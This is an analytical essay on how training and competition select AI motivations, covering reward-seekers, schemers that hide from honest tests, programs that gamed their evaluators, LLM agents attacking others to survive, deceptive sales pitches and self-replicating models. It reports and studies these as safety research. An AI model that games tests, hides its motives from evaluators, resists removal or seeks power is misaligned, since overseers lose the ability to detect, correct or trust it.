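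The remaining family, which Mallen and Shlegeris call *kludges*, consists of mixtures of narrower motives that together produce the best behaviour. The coding AI might want to pass every test and, separately, to please the reward model, without caring about reward or anything that follows from it. A kludge can include plain rules and habits, and some of its motives may operate only in certain settings. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a model that cared about cheating in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

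An AI with a kludge of narrow motives does badly on unfamiliar tasks because none of its motives fits them yet. An AI that wants reward can work out what earns reward on a new task, so training on varied tasks should strengthen general motives and weaken narrow ones. How far this happens depends on how varied training is. If developers use only a handful of scoring methods, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

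In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen explains why these distinctions matter even though all the fittest patterns behave identically in training. After deployment, an AI that wants long-term power may disable oversight or shape the values of its successors. Mallen also describes a kludge tuned to do well in its training tasks, which is unlikely to do anything so unprecedented. Both would have cheated on the mistaken test, so someone who sees an AI cheat knows that its motives are not quite what the developers intended, but not whether it is dangerous.

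### What breaks the tie

If several motivations are equally fit, other influences determine which of them an AI ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences *implicit priors*, by analogy with Bayesian reasoning. In Bayes's rule, the odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis. In the analogy, an advantage in fitness corresponds to the evidence. If a schemer and a reward-seeker behave identically in training, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay unchanged.

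In theory, a difference in fitness can overcome a strong prior. Suppose the intended motivation starts with 1,000 times as much influence as a cheating one, and each round multiplies a motivation's influence in proportion to its reward. If the intended motivation earns 13 per round and the cheating one earns 15, the cheating motivation overtakes it after 49 rounds. If both earned 15, the intended motivation would keep its 1,000-fold advantage however many rounds passed.

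Real training selects imperfectly because it can only strengthen behaviour that the AI tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without attempting some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded. These models stay closer to what they learned in *pretraining*, the earlier stage that trains them to imitate text. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore don't expect dangerously capable AIs to be perfectly fit either, although they expect imitation to matter less as developers train models more heavily on rewards.

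The other priors point in different directions. Fitness-seeking and scheming are simple in that one motive covers every situation. A speed prior favours fitness-seekers over schemers, because a reward-seeker pursues reward directly, while a schemer that wants paperclips must first reason that reward leads to power and power to paperclips. It favours kludges over both. There are more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, since almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming, while only a few goals count as fitness-seeking. One reader objected that a count of possible goals is worthless without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, since far more possible networks memorise their training examples than learn the general rule behind them, yet training often finds the general rule.

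An instrumental value might also become a terminal one. If a schemer only pursues reward throughout training, it never uses the part of itself that would tell it when to stop. That part may decay, leaving a reward-seeker. This is a better argument than Berglas and Hendrycks's own for expecting agents to value fitness itself, because the patient paperclip maker might lose its original goal after saving resources for long enough. However, the argument requires a process that keeps altering the agent, so it does not apply to an agent that copies itself exactly.

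Developers can also describe the character they want in documents that the model learns from, which may make the intended motivation more likely to form. If it forms early and the rewards contain few mistakes, there is little selection pressure to displace it.

### How testing by developers changes the pressure

So far the model assumes that developers train an AI and then release it. In practice they also test it and change the training if they dislike what they find. This adds another round of selection, and its criteria may conflict with those of training. An AI that cheats for reward does well in training but may fail the tests.

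An *honest test* can separate motivations that ordinary training cannot. Developers put the AI in an isolated environment, give it real control over its own rewards and truthfully tell it so. A reward-seeker sets its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will respond by retraining it. An *influence-seeker*, a fitness-seeker that wants to keep its influence by whatever means, turns down the reward and stays hidden, as does a competent schemer.

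Discarding models that fail behavioural tests helps developers but leaves them with a harder problem. Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 40 have the intended motives, 40 are reward-seekers, 10 are influence-seekers and 10 are schemers. The tests catch 90 per cent of the reward-seekers, 10 per cent of the influence-seekers and schemers, and none of the models with the intended motives. Of the 62 models left, 65 per cent have the intended motives, up from 40 per cent. But influence-seekers and schemers, which made up 20 of the 60 bad models before testing, make up 18 of the 22 that remain.

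Developers usually retrain a model that fails instead of discarding it, and retraining could be worse. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen warns that a reward-seeker retrained on honest tests may learn not to believe them. It may never have believed them, since it cannot easily know that the developers will keep their word. Mallen and Shlegeris also suspect that training on close copies of the tests made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat better at noticing when it was being tested.

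Mallen's essay distinguishes three fitness-seekers by what they want:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode.
- A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants a high score for the single action it is taking now.
- A *deployment-influence seeker* wants to be the one doing the work after release, even if this costs it reward.

The score for an action is its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

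Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less later rewards count. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of the episode. If γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return, which equals the episode's reward. Wanting a high return and wanting a high episode reward therefore lead to identical behaviour, so training cannot favour either.

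They behave differently if developers also grade individual actions, because an AI that cares only about its current action may then pursue a high grade for that action at the expense of its other actions. Mallen thinks such an AI might be the safest of the three, because a single action is unlikely to be enough to seize power and the AI has less reason to make its other actions succeed. He doesn't put much trust in this argument, though.

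Limits on training updates can also make an AI that wants high returns choose differently from one that wants influence. Many algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, often to about 20 per cent. Suppose a return of 5 is enough to reach the limit. An AI that wants high returns would prefer a one in ten chance of 100 to a certain 5, because the gamble averages 10. But a return of 100 strengthens the pattern behind the choice no more than a return of 5 does, and the gamble succeeds only one time in ten. An AI that wants influence would therefore take the certain 5, which strengthens its pattern every time.

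A reward-on-the-episode seeker becomes more dangerous as its episodes get longer. It has no time to take over anything if an episode ends when it finishes one small program, but it might if it treats a whole year's deployment as one episode. An influence-seeker may behave well for as long as bad behaviour would get it removed, but nobody could remove it if it ever gained total control.

Mallen expects competition to make this harder. Developers who keep finding signs of bad motives can release the model anyway, train against the signs until they disappear, or fall behind their rivals. They still have a choice, and he says they could fairly easily avoid overfitting to the tests if they weren't racing. But his argument means that breeding can fail through the breeders' own efforts, as Müller and his colleagues feared, even if the original fault was easy to see.

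### Where the model stops

The model covers only selection on behaviour, but other things also shape what an AI wants. If researchers could reliably read an AI's motives from its internal computations, they could choose between two AIs that always behaved alike. Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that present methods would keep working if used this way on a large scale, but nothing rules it out in principle.

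Another omission is reflection. An AI that thinks about its goals may change them, and Mallen says in his later essay that this "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". He expects fitness-seeking in particular to be unstable under reflection. An AI that cares mainly about its current reward and slightly about the distant future has some reason to preserve its concern for the future, but little reason to preserve its concern for current reward. It is also unclear what wanting "reward" would mean for an AI that fully controlled the reward process or was deciding what to do with the stars.

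Ideas may also spread between copies of an AI, for instance through shared memory, which Mallen compares to human culture. The order of events in training can matter too, since an AI caught cheating early on may never try a subtler cheat that would have been rewarded. For these reasons, the model seems more useful for working out which motives training cannot distinguish than for predicting which one will emerge.

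### What selection did to human values

Humans are the one species whose motives we know from the inside, and selection has acted on our ancestors for billions of years. It favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts the gene copies that an individual passes on through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. Yet Yudkowsky observes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that nobody is born with an aversion to condoms.

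He and Soares explain this in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel that understood winter, hunger and mating could store nuts as part of a plan to spread its genes. But squirrels had to survive the winter long before any could plan this way, so selection favoured those with an urge to hide nuts. The urge is a *proxy*, something that went along with fitness in past conditions and that the animal values instead of fitness. Proxies can be crude. Beavers, for example, plug holes where they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

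The human taste for sugar is a proxy for nourishment. While sweet food was mostly fruit, someone who liked sweetness and someone who cared about nutrition would have eaten much the same meals, so selection did little to favour the second, more complicated motive. Once people invented sweets, the two motives led to different diets. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares described a small gap between motive and training that became "a big difference when we had a technological upgrade".

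Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is repeating this pattern. Training often rewarded chatbots for flattery, and the two argue that chatbots have acquired something like a basic urge to flatter.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) addresses the obvious objection that most people love their children. He asks whether parents would stop caring about their children if the children exchanged their genomes for silicon. He also asks whether the reader would agree to die and be replaced by something that used the same atoms to spread the reader's genes as widely as possible. A being that valued only genetic fitness would gladly accept.

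### Replies to the human example

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) disputes the premise that selection targets fitness. He imagines a breeder who wants light-coloured moths and starts with 100, of which 36 are light, 48 intermediate and 16 dark. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. This raises the gene variant for lightness from 60 to 67.5 per cent of the total. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5. These values only measure how strongly the breeder selected for his actual target, light colour.

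Sotala argues that in nature the traits under selection keep changing. Some bacteria make a poison and its antidote. While these bacteria are rare, the poison kills their competitors. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that stop making it, and later those that stop making the antidote too. After that, making the poison becomes an advantage again. Developers, by contrast, can train an AI towards the same target throughout.

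Sotala also denies that people have abandoned the goals that selection gave them. Sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, because parents could kill or neglect a baby. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. So selection must also have favoured wanting children and wanting to look after them, and it balanced these desires against others. A 2022 survey found that 78 per cent of respondents had children or wanted them. Sotala suggests that if humans have kept to such a mixture, an AI trained to care about one thing might keep to it even more firmly.

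The literature partly supports his terminology. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that under each of four definitions of fitness, fitness measures the intensity of selection. Philosophers still disagree about what selection is. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* contrasts accounts based on differences in fitness with accounts based on what a trait causes.

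A reader replied to Sotala that a moth breeder picks a colour and so determines which moths are fit, while in the wild the surroundings determine which colour survives. In nature, the reader argued, reproduction is therefore closer to being the target than either colour is. More importantly, the drives that once led to many descendants now lead to fewer, which is enough for the argument about AI. Sotala accepted that a trained goal may have quite different effects in new conditions, but rejected the stronger claim that the human record gives us reason to expect AI to swerve catastrophically.

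Yudkowsky and Soares can be right and so can Sotala, and their disagreement about the word "target" matters less than it seems. If the target was fitness, selection produced creatures that want something else. If the target was particular drives, selection succeeded, but those drives are what Yudkowsky and Soares call proxies. Sotala's best point is about how much of what selection produced survives a change in conditions, but one species is very little evidence about that. Most people still want children, which is reassuring mainly if AI training resembles selection for parental love more than selection for a sweet tooth.

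Another reply is that humans have been a huge success for evolution. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures this success by the number of copies of human genes, and a participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution* calls humanity "an excellent example of inner alignment success", meaning that people turned out to want what selection trained them for. But a population of eight billion is evidence of what humans have done so far. The paperclip agent also grows successfully until it starts spending. Few men offer themselves to every sperm bank that would take them, as a man who wanted only to spread his genes would.

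The comparison with breeding is a stronger reply. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that breeding is a better analogy than natural selection because developers choose the conditions an AI learns in, as breeders do, whereas natural selection involves no such choice. Quintin Pope adds in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution shaped human minds indirectly, through genes that set up a learning process, while developers train the whole system directly.

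Developers could have offered the sugar-lover a bowl of sweets during training and penalised it for eating them. Such tests should let developers rule out many bad motives that natural selection would not have removed, but they cover only situations that developers can think of and stage convincingly. Developers cannot safely give an AI control of the world to see what it does, and a capable schemer behaves differently only if it believes the opportunity is real.

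Natural selection is also still changing how people respond to contraception. Suppose people who strongly want children have 2.5 each, the others have 1.5, and children always inherit their parents' attitude. If the first group begins as a tenth of the population, it becomes the majority within five generations. Attitudes are inherited much less reliably than this, so the real change would be slower. Reality would still be correcting a value, as the critics say it does. But the new value would be a love of children, not of genes, and parents who felt it might happily let their children move to silicon.

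### Which senses of "arbitrary" survive

Humans are good evidence that some outside pressure acts on terminal values. People across the world like food, company and children for their own sake, which would be a strange coincidence if selection had played no part.

AI values are only partly predictable. A forecaster can use fitness to predict that the survivors of a long competition will tend to gather resources and protect themselves, and that a heavily trained model will tend to value something that correlated with reward. To predict what these systems would use the resources for, the forecaster also has to know the priors, and there is little evidence about them.

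The orthogonality thesis still holds. Selection narrows the range of terminal values but doesn't fix them, because any two that lead to the same behaviour throughout selection are equally fit. The 100 agents that valued human welfare did as well in the competition as the 890 paperclip agents, which outnumbered them almost nine to one from the start.

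## Experiments with evolving programs and competing language models

The paperclip and welfare agents are imaginary, but researchers have studied real competition between programs since around 1990, and more recently between language models. People cite three different kinds of results as evidence that AI will become selfish. In some experiments, selection changes a population. In others, agents act selfishly because they learned to from human writing, without having been selected for it. Others show only that an AI system can copy itself, which natural selection may build on but which is not selection.

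### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a system Ray built in which computer programs copy themselves. Each program is a string of simple instructions with its own virtual processor. The programs compete for processor time and for space in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, that could find its own beginning and end, set aside memory for an offspring and copy itself there. Copying sometimes introduces random errors. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts to delete programs, mostly old ones and those that make many mistakes.

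Ray gave the ancestor only the ability to copy itself, but parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took his laptop less than an hour to run. The ancestor finds its parts by searching for markers, and one kind of parasite could arise from a single error that turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced an offspring with no copying routine. That offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, so it used a neighbour's routine. It also had less to copy than its host.

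Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Hyper-parasites evolved later. They captured the parasites' processors, used them to copy themselves, and drove the parasites extinct. The remaining programs were close relatives, and among them Ray found some that could reproduce only in groups, and then cheats that exploited the groups.

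Tierra is a clear case of selection without a breeder. Ray set no test of merit because he thought organisms had to be free to "invent their own fitness functions". He still chose the environment, which affected the outcome. Small programs have an advantage if every program gets an equal slice of processor time, but not if the slices are proportional to program size.

The parasites are selfish by Hendrycks's behavioural definition, but they are programs of 45 instructions, with no model of the world and nothing anyone would call a terminal value. Tierra is good evidence that unsupervised selection can produce exploitation and some cooperation, but it is not evidence about what a more sophisticated agent would come to want.

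### Organisms that hid their speed when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and he had to stop them from simply evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

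Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. This let them pass the test and then copy themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and they now performed these tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and the survivors went on to copy themselves faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

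In Ofria's experiment, selection produced something that works like deception in programs too simple to intend it. Some mutants happened to be slow on the test inputs and fast elsewhere, and his test removed their competitors. Boudry and Friederich called it circular to explain selfish AI by deception, but this behavior evolved in programs that had no hidden aims.

The story supports Müller and colleagues' worry about breeders who judge systems by outward behaviour. Ofria noticed the problem only because he could also measure copying rates outside the test. Repeated tests would have helped with the organisms that behaved at random, since one that performs a task half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten independent tests.

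In one experiment, GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, scored programs by comparing their output with files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and every program then received full marks. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 such stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection gives little idea of how often such results occur.

### A market of language models

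*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is probably the cleanest test of selection among language-model agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In every round, the agents received the same problem, which required multiplying five-digit numbers.

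Each agent started with 1,000 units of money, earned 100 for any answer and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced it, using a prompt adapted from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude rewrote the prompt and was told to vary it, but was not told what would be profitable.

One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. Nobody told the agents about the payments or about bankruptcy, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan around the rules. In a third condition without any market, two agents chosen at random disappeared each round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

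| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Fines for mistakes** | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| **Charges for tokens** | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| **Random replacement** | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The payment rules explain these results. With fines, an agent that is right with probability a earns 100 − 500(1 − a) per round on average, which is positive only if a is above 80 per cent. With charges, an agent makes a profit only if it writes fewer than 100 tokens. The average starting agent lost about 210 units a round in either market and would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds. In the last round, the average agent in the market with charges was still losing 60 units, so selection was probably not complete.

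Accuracy also rose under random replacement, though with ten runs this might be chance. Claude may tend to rewrite prompts in ways that encourage more careful work. If so, part of the 57-point rise in the market with fines belongs to the copying part of the Price equation and not to selection. That part is hard to estimate because random replacement involved more rewriting, with two new agents a round compared with an average of 0.74 in the market with fines. The collapse in the other market is easier to interpret, since selection there overcame any push from the rewriting. In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. One surviving prompt included the words "Silence is mandatory".

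In the market with charges, accuracy fell because models make more mistakes when they write out less of their working, not because anything rewarded wrong answers. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selecting for brevity also selected for less accurate agents. Müller and colleagues fear a similar link between intelligence and skill at escaping control.

Links between traits can also protect a good one. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that secreted a substance that helped their neighbours but put themselves at a disadvantage. When researchers increased that disadvantage, most populations quickly lost the genes for secretion. Some kept them, even when the researchers repeated the experiment many times, because those genes overlapped with others the organism needed to survive, so a mutation that stopped secretion was likely to do serious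 damage as well. Concern for people might survive competition in the same way if it were closely tied to something that made an AI useful, but this is only an analogy.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless answers to selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it. The comparison seems to describe the behaviour fairly, but this market paid in full for wrong answers, which customers who check their purchases would not do. They also tested only one model on one task, after a pilot in which they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. Most importantly for the argument about values, all the agents ran on the same unchanged model, so selection changed their instructions but may not have changed their values.

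### Advice handed down between generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had earlier studied whether agents become more generous over generations. In their game, each agent starts with 10 units. Agents meet in random pairs, and one of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. After the last round, the half with the most units survive and pass on advice to new agents, who use it to form their own strategies.

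Donors also see information about the recipient's reputation. The recipient gets 2 units for every unit the donor gives, so under the rule for indirect reciprocity, giving can persist if agents know each other's reputations more than half the time.

According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. The rule for survival was the same each time, so the difference must come from the models. Generous agents may have outlasted the others, or Claude may just write a slightly more generous strategy each time it receives advice, which would not require selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule out the second explanation, because it has nothing like the random replacement in the later study. They also told the agents that only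 the best half would survive, so the agents could work out a strategy from what they had learned in training.

According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary of *Evolving deception* (2026), Ying and colleagues had agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrite their own instructions based on experience. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. But no agent replaced another, so competition changed individual agents without removing the honest ones.

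### Models trained to win customers, voters and attention

Competition can also affect a model through its training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, messages for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote competing messages for each one, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

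The trained models generally won more often than their untrained versions. GPT-4o checked the messages for bad behaviour such as misleading claims and disinformation, and found more of it from the trained models in 18 of 20 comparisons, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

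The most dramatic figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 to 49 posts in a set of 1,024. The two exceptions were both in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78 per cent to 6.64 or 5.53 per cent, depending on the training method.

Some of the headline figures also combine results from different models. The abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share, which came from Llama, with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, which came from Qwen. Llama's own election disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent, so the result is no less worrying when both figures come from the same model.

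The results were weaker with a different simulated audience, which is a bigger reason for caution. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, populist rhetoric still rose by 19 per cent on average and misleading sales claims by 18 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

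It is also unclear whether deception helped the models win. After the simpler kind of training, Qwen made 57 per cent more misleading sales claims but won only 50.08 per cent of its contests against the untrained version. The misleading claims may have accompanied some other feature of the preferred pitches, such as enthusiasm or detail. The win rates are for whole models, so they do not show whether the misleading messages were the ones that won.

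Real people preferred one trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they were only reading descriptions, and could not return a case that had been falsely described as silicone. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish made-up claims because they can check facts elsewhere.

The study shows selection acting on patterns of behaviour inside a model rather than on a population of agents. It does not show which of the possible motivations produced the winning messages. El and Zou also chose to reward only the audience's approval. A company might do the same, though it might run into restrictions. OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it, but they found no comparable rule for sales or social media.

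### Survival behaviour without selection

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from food, and dies if it runs out of energy. It can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Each agent receives these rules but no instruction to survive.

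In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half. One attacker's message to its victim began, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials, while GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. The percentages are consistent with six trials per model, in which case GPT-4o would have attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 8 per cent of the time.

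In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure, sometimes from beyond a strip of deadly poison. The poison reduced compliance from 100 to 33 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But the instructions warned that an agent would die soon after stepping on the poison, so even an agent that wanted only the treasure would have a reason to value survival instrumentally, as a means of reaching it.

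Although the agents reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially in one experiment with plenty of food, none of this is natural selection. Parents and offspring ran on the same model with the same basic instructions, so there were no lasting inherited differences for selection to act on. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the models' training text, in which people constantly reason about how to survive.

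Boudry would say that the models were continuing a story. The instructions supplied one, with mentions of dying and killing and a request that each agent describe its "thoughts and feelings". The effect of the game sentence fits this explanation, because that sentence changes the story but not the danger. Masumori and Ikegami instead conclude that GPT-4o's aggression outside the game may reflect a genuine survival instinct. There were too few trials to show which explanation is right.

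Selection could still act on behaviour learned from text. If agents that share and agents that attack competed in the same world, and each passed its model to its offspring, one type might well replace the other. Masumori and Ikegami report results for each model separately, so their results don't show which type would last.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved agents that write software. They started with one agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit files. At each step, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent studies records of its performance, proposes an improvement and makes the change in a copy of its code. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

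After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts before choosing the best. They also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used during the evolution, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent.

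Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, so selection is at work here. But people choose the tests and set the rule for picking parents, and the agents cannot edit either. The rule also favors agents with few offspring, and no agent in the archive ever dies. This leniency mattered because the best agent's line of descent includes two temporary falls in performance, and progress suffered when Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest version. A market that immediately bankrupted every agent that fell behind might have eliminated that line.

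The underlying language model stayed the same, so the experiment is evidence about the evolution of skills rather than values. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents, but they warn that if a test does not measure safety, repeated self-modification could amplify faults that the test does not catch.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents control over more of the process. Agents in the earlier system followed a fixed procedure for finding improvements, which the newer agents can rewrite too. Some of their changes, such as a lasting memory of earlier results, also helped in subjects outside those in which they had evolved. People still set the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. A preliminary experiment explores whether the system could improve that rule automatically. If agents eventually controlled both the rule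 and the tests, people would no longer decide which agents reproduce.

### The means to replicate

An outside program handles reproduction in all these experiments with language models, but other researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, found that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could. *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026) reports that models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues cited these experiments against Boudry.

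Both results concern ability and do not show that any trait has become more common because systems with it made more copies. Continued spread alone requires each copy to make, on average, more than one successful copy before somebody removes it. If a third of attempts succeed, that takes more than three attempts per copy.

Selection also needs inherited differences, and exact copies of a model have none. Ray noted that computer viruses and worms can copy themselves but do not evolve. He thought one obstacle was that almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. Even so, he ran Tierra only on a simulated computer, partly because he feared that code evolving on real machines could produce viruses that were hard to eradicate.

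Instructions in plain language are much less fragile than machine code. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment produced 1,751 evolved prompts, and every agent submitted an answer in every round. A system that could copy itself and also rewrite its own instructions might therefore meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. The replication tests demonstrate the first ability and the market experiment comes close to demonstrating the second, but neither combines the two in one system.

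### ChatGPT and its users

Selection is harder to isolate outside the laboratory, but two episodes at OpenAI in 2025 resemble it. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in trials with a small number of users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off.

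This looks like selection on behaviour during training. Users tended to approve of flattering answers, and training strengthened whatever produced them. OpenAI then discarded the flattering version, as a breeder would discard a bad result. It could act quickly because the flattery was obvious and the previous version was still available, but a subtler change that users liked might have remained.

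In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. GPT-4o fits Hendrycks's example of a chatbot too charming to retire, though nothing suggests that it was trying to stay in service.

GPT-4o's charm raised its fitness, but by Godfrey-Smith's standard this is at most a partial case of natural selection. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after its reprieve, when by the company's own count only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

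## Which preferences survive competition between firms and investors

Companies can disappear for lack of customers, as GPT-4o did. Economists were studying selection among firms and their owners long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Some of their results bear on whether an owner's ultimate goals affect how well the owner does.

### Profit without a wish for profit

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists do not need the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Managers who cannot foresee the results of a decision cannot know which choice would maximise profit, but firms that make profits still survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were trying to achieve.

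He imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by car and choose their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only people still driving are on that road, and an observer might call them wise, though they were only lucky. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, though no traveller has changed direction.

The same reasoning lets an economist predict how firms will respond to higher wages even if every manager says he ignores wages when hiring. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine have lower costs, so more of them survive and the average number of workers per machine falls.

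Market selection can be lenient. Alchian stresses that a firm needs positive profits, which it can earn by outperforming its actual competitors, and he compares this to a race that somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. A firm with a comfortable lead can spend its surplus on whatever its owner likes. The economist Stephen Enke argued a year later that strong competition removes this slack, so that only firms performing close to the best possible level survive in the long run. An AI owner's freedom to act on its own values would then depend on how strong its competition is.

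A firm's long survival is weak evidence that its character helped it survive. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen. An AI-run company might likewise outlast thousands of rivals without any help from its values.

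### Whether firms can evolve

Alchian named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, thinks the counterpart of heredity is far too weak. Incompetent firms do go bankrupt, but much of a firm's character comes from its senior staff, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If each spin-off keeps half of what made its parent unusual, only 6 per cent is left after four generations, so the effects of earlier selection are mostly lost. DNA, by contrast, acquires about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to keep spreading for hundreds of generations, and for other genes that depend on it to evolve afterwards.

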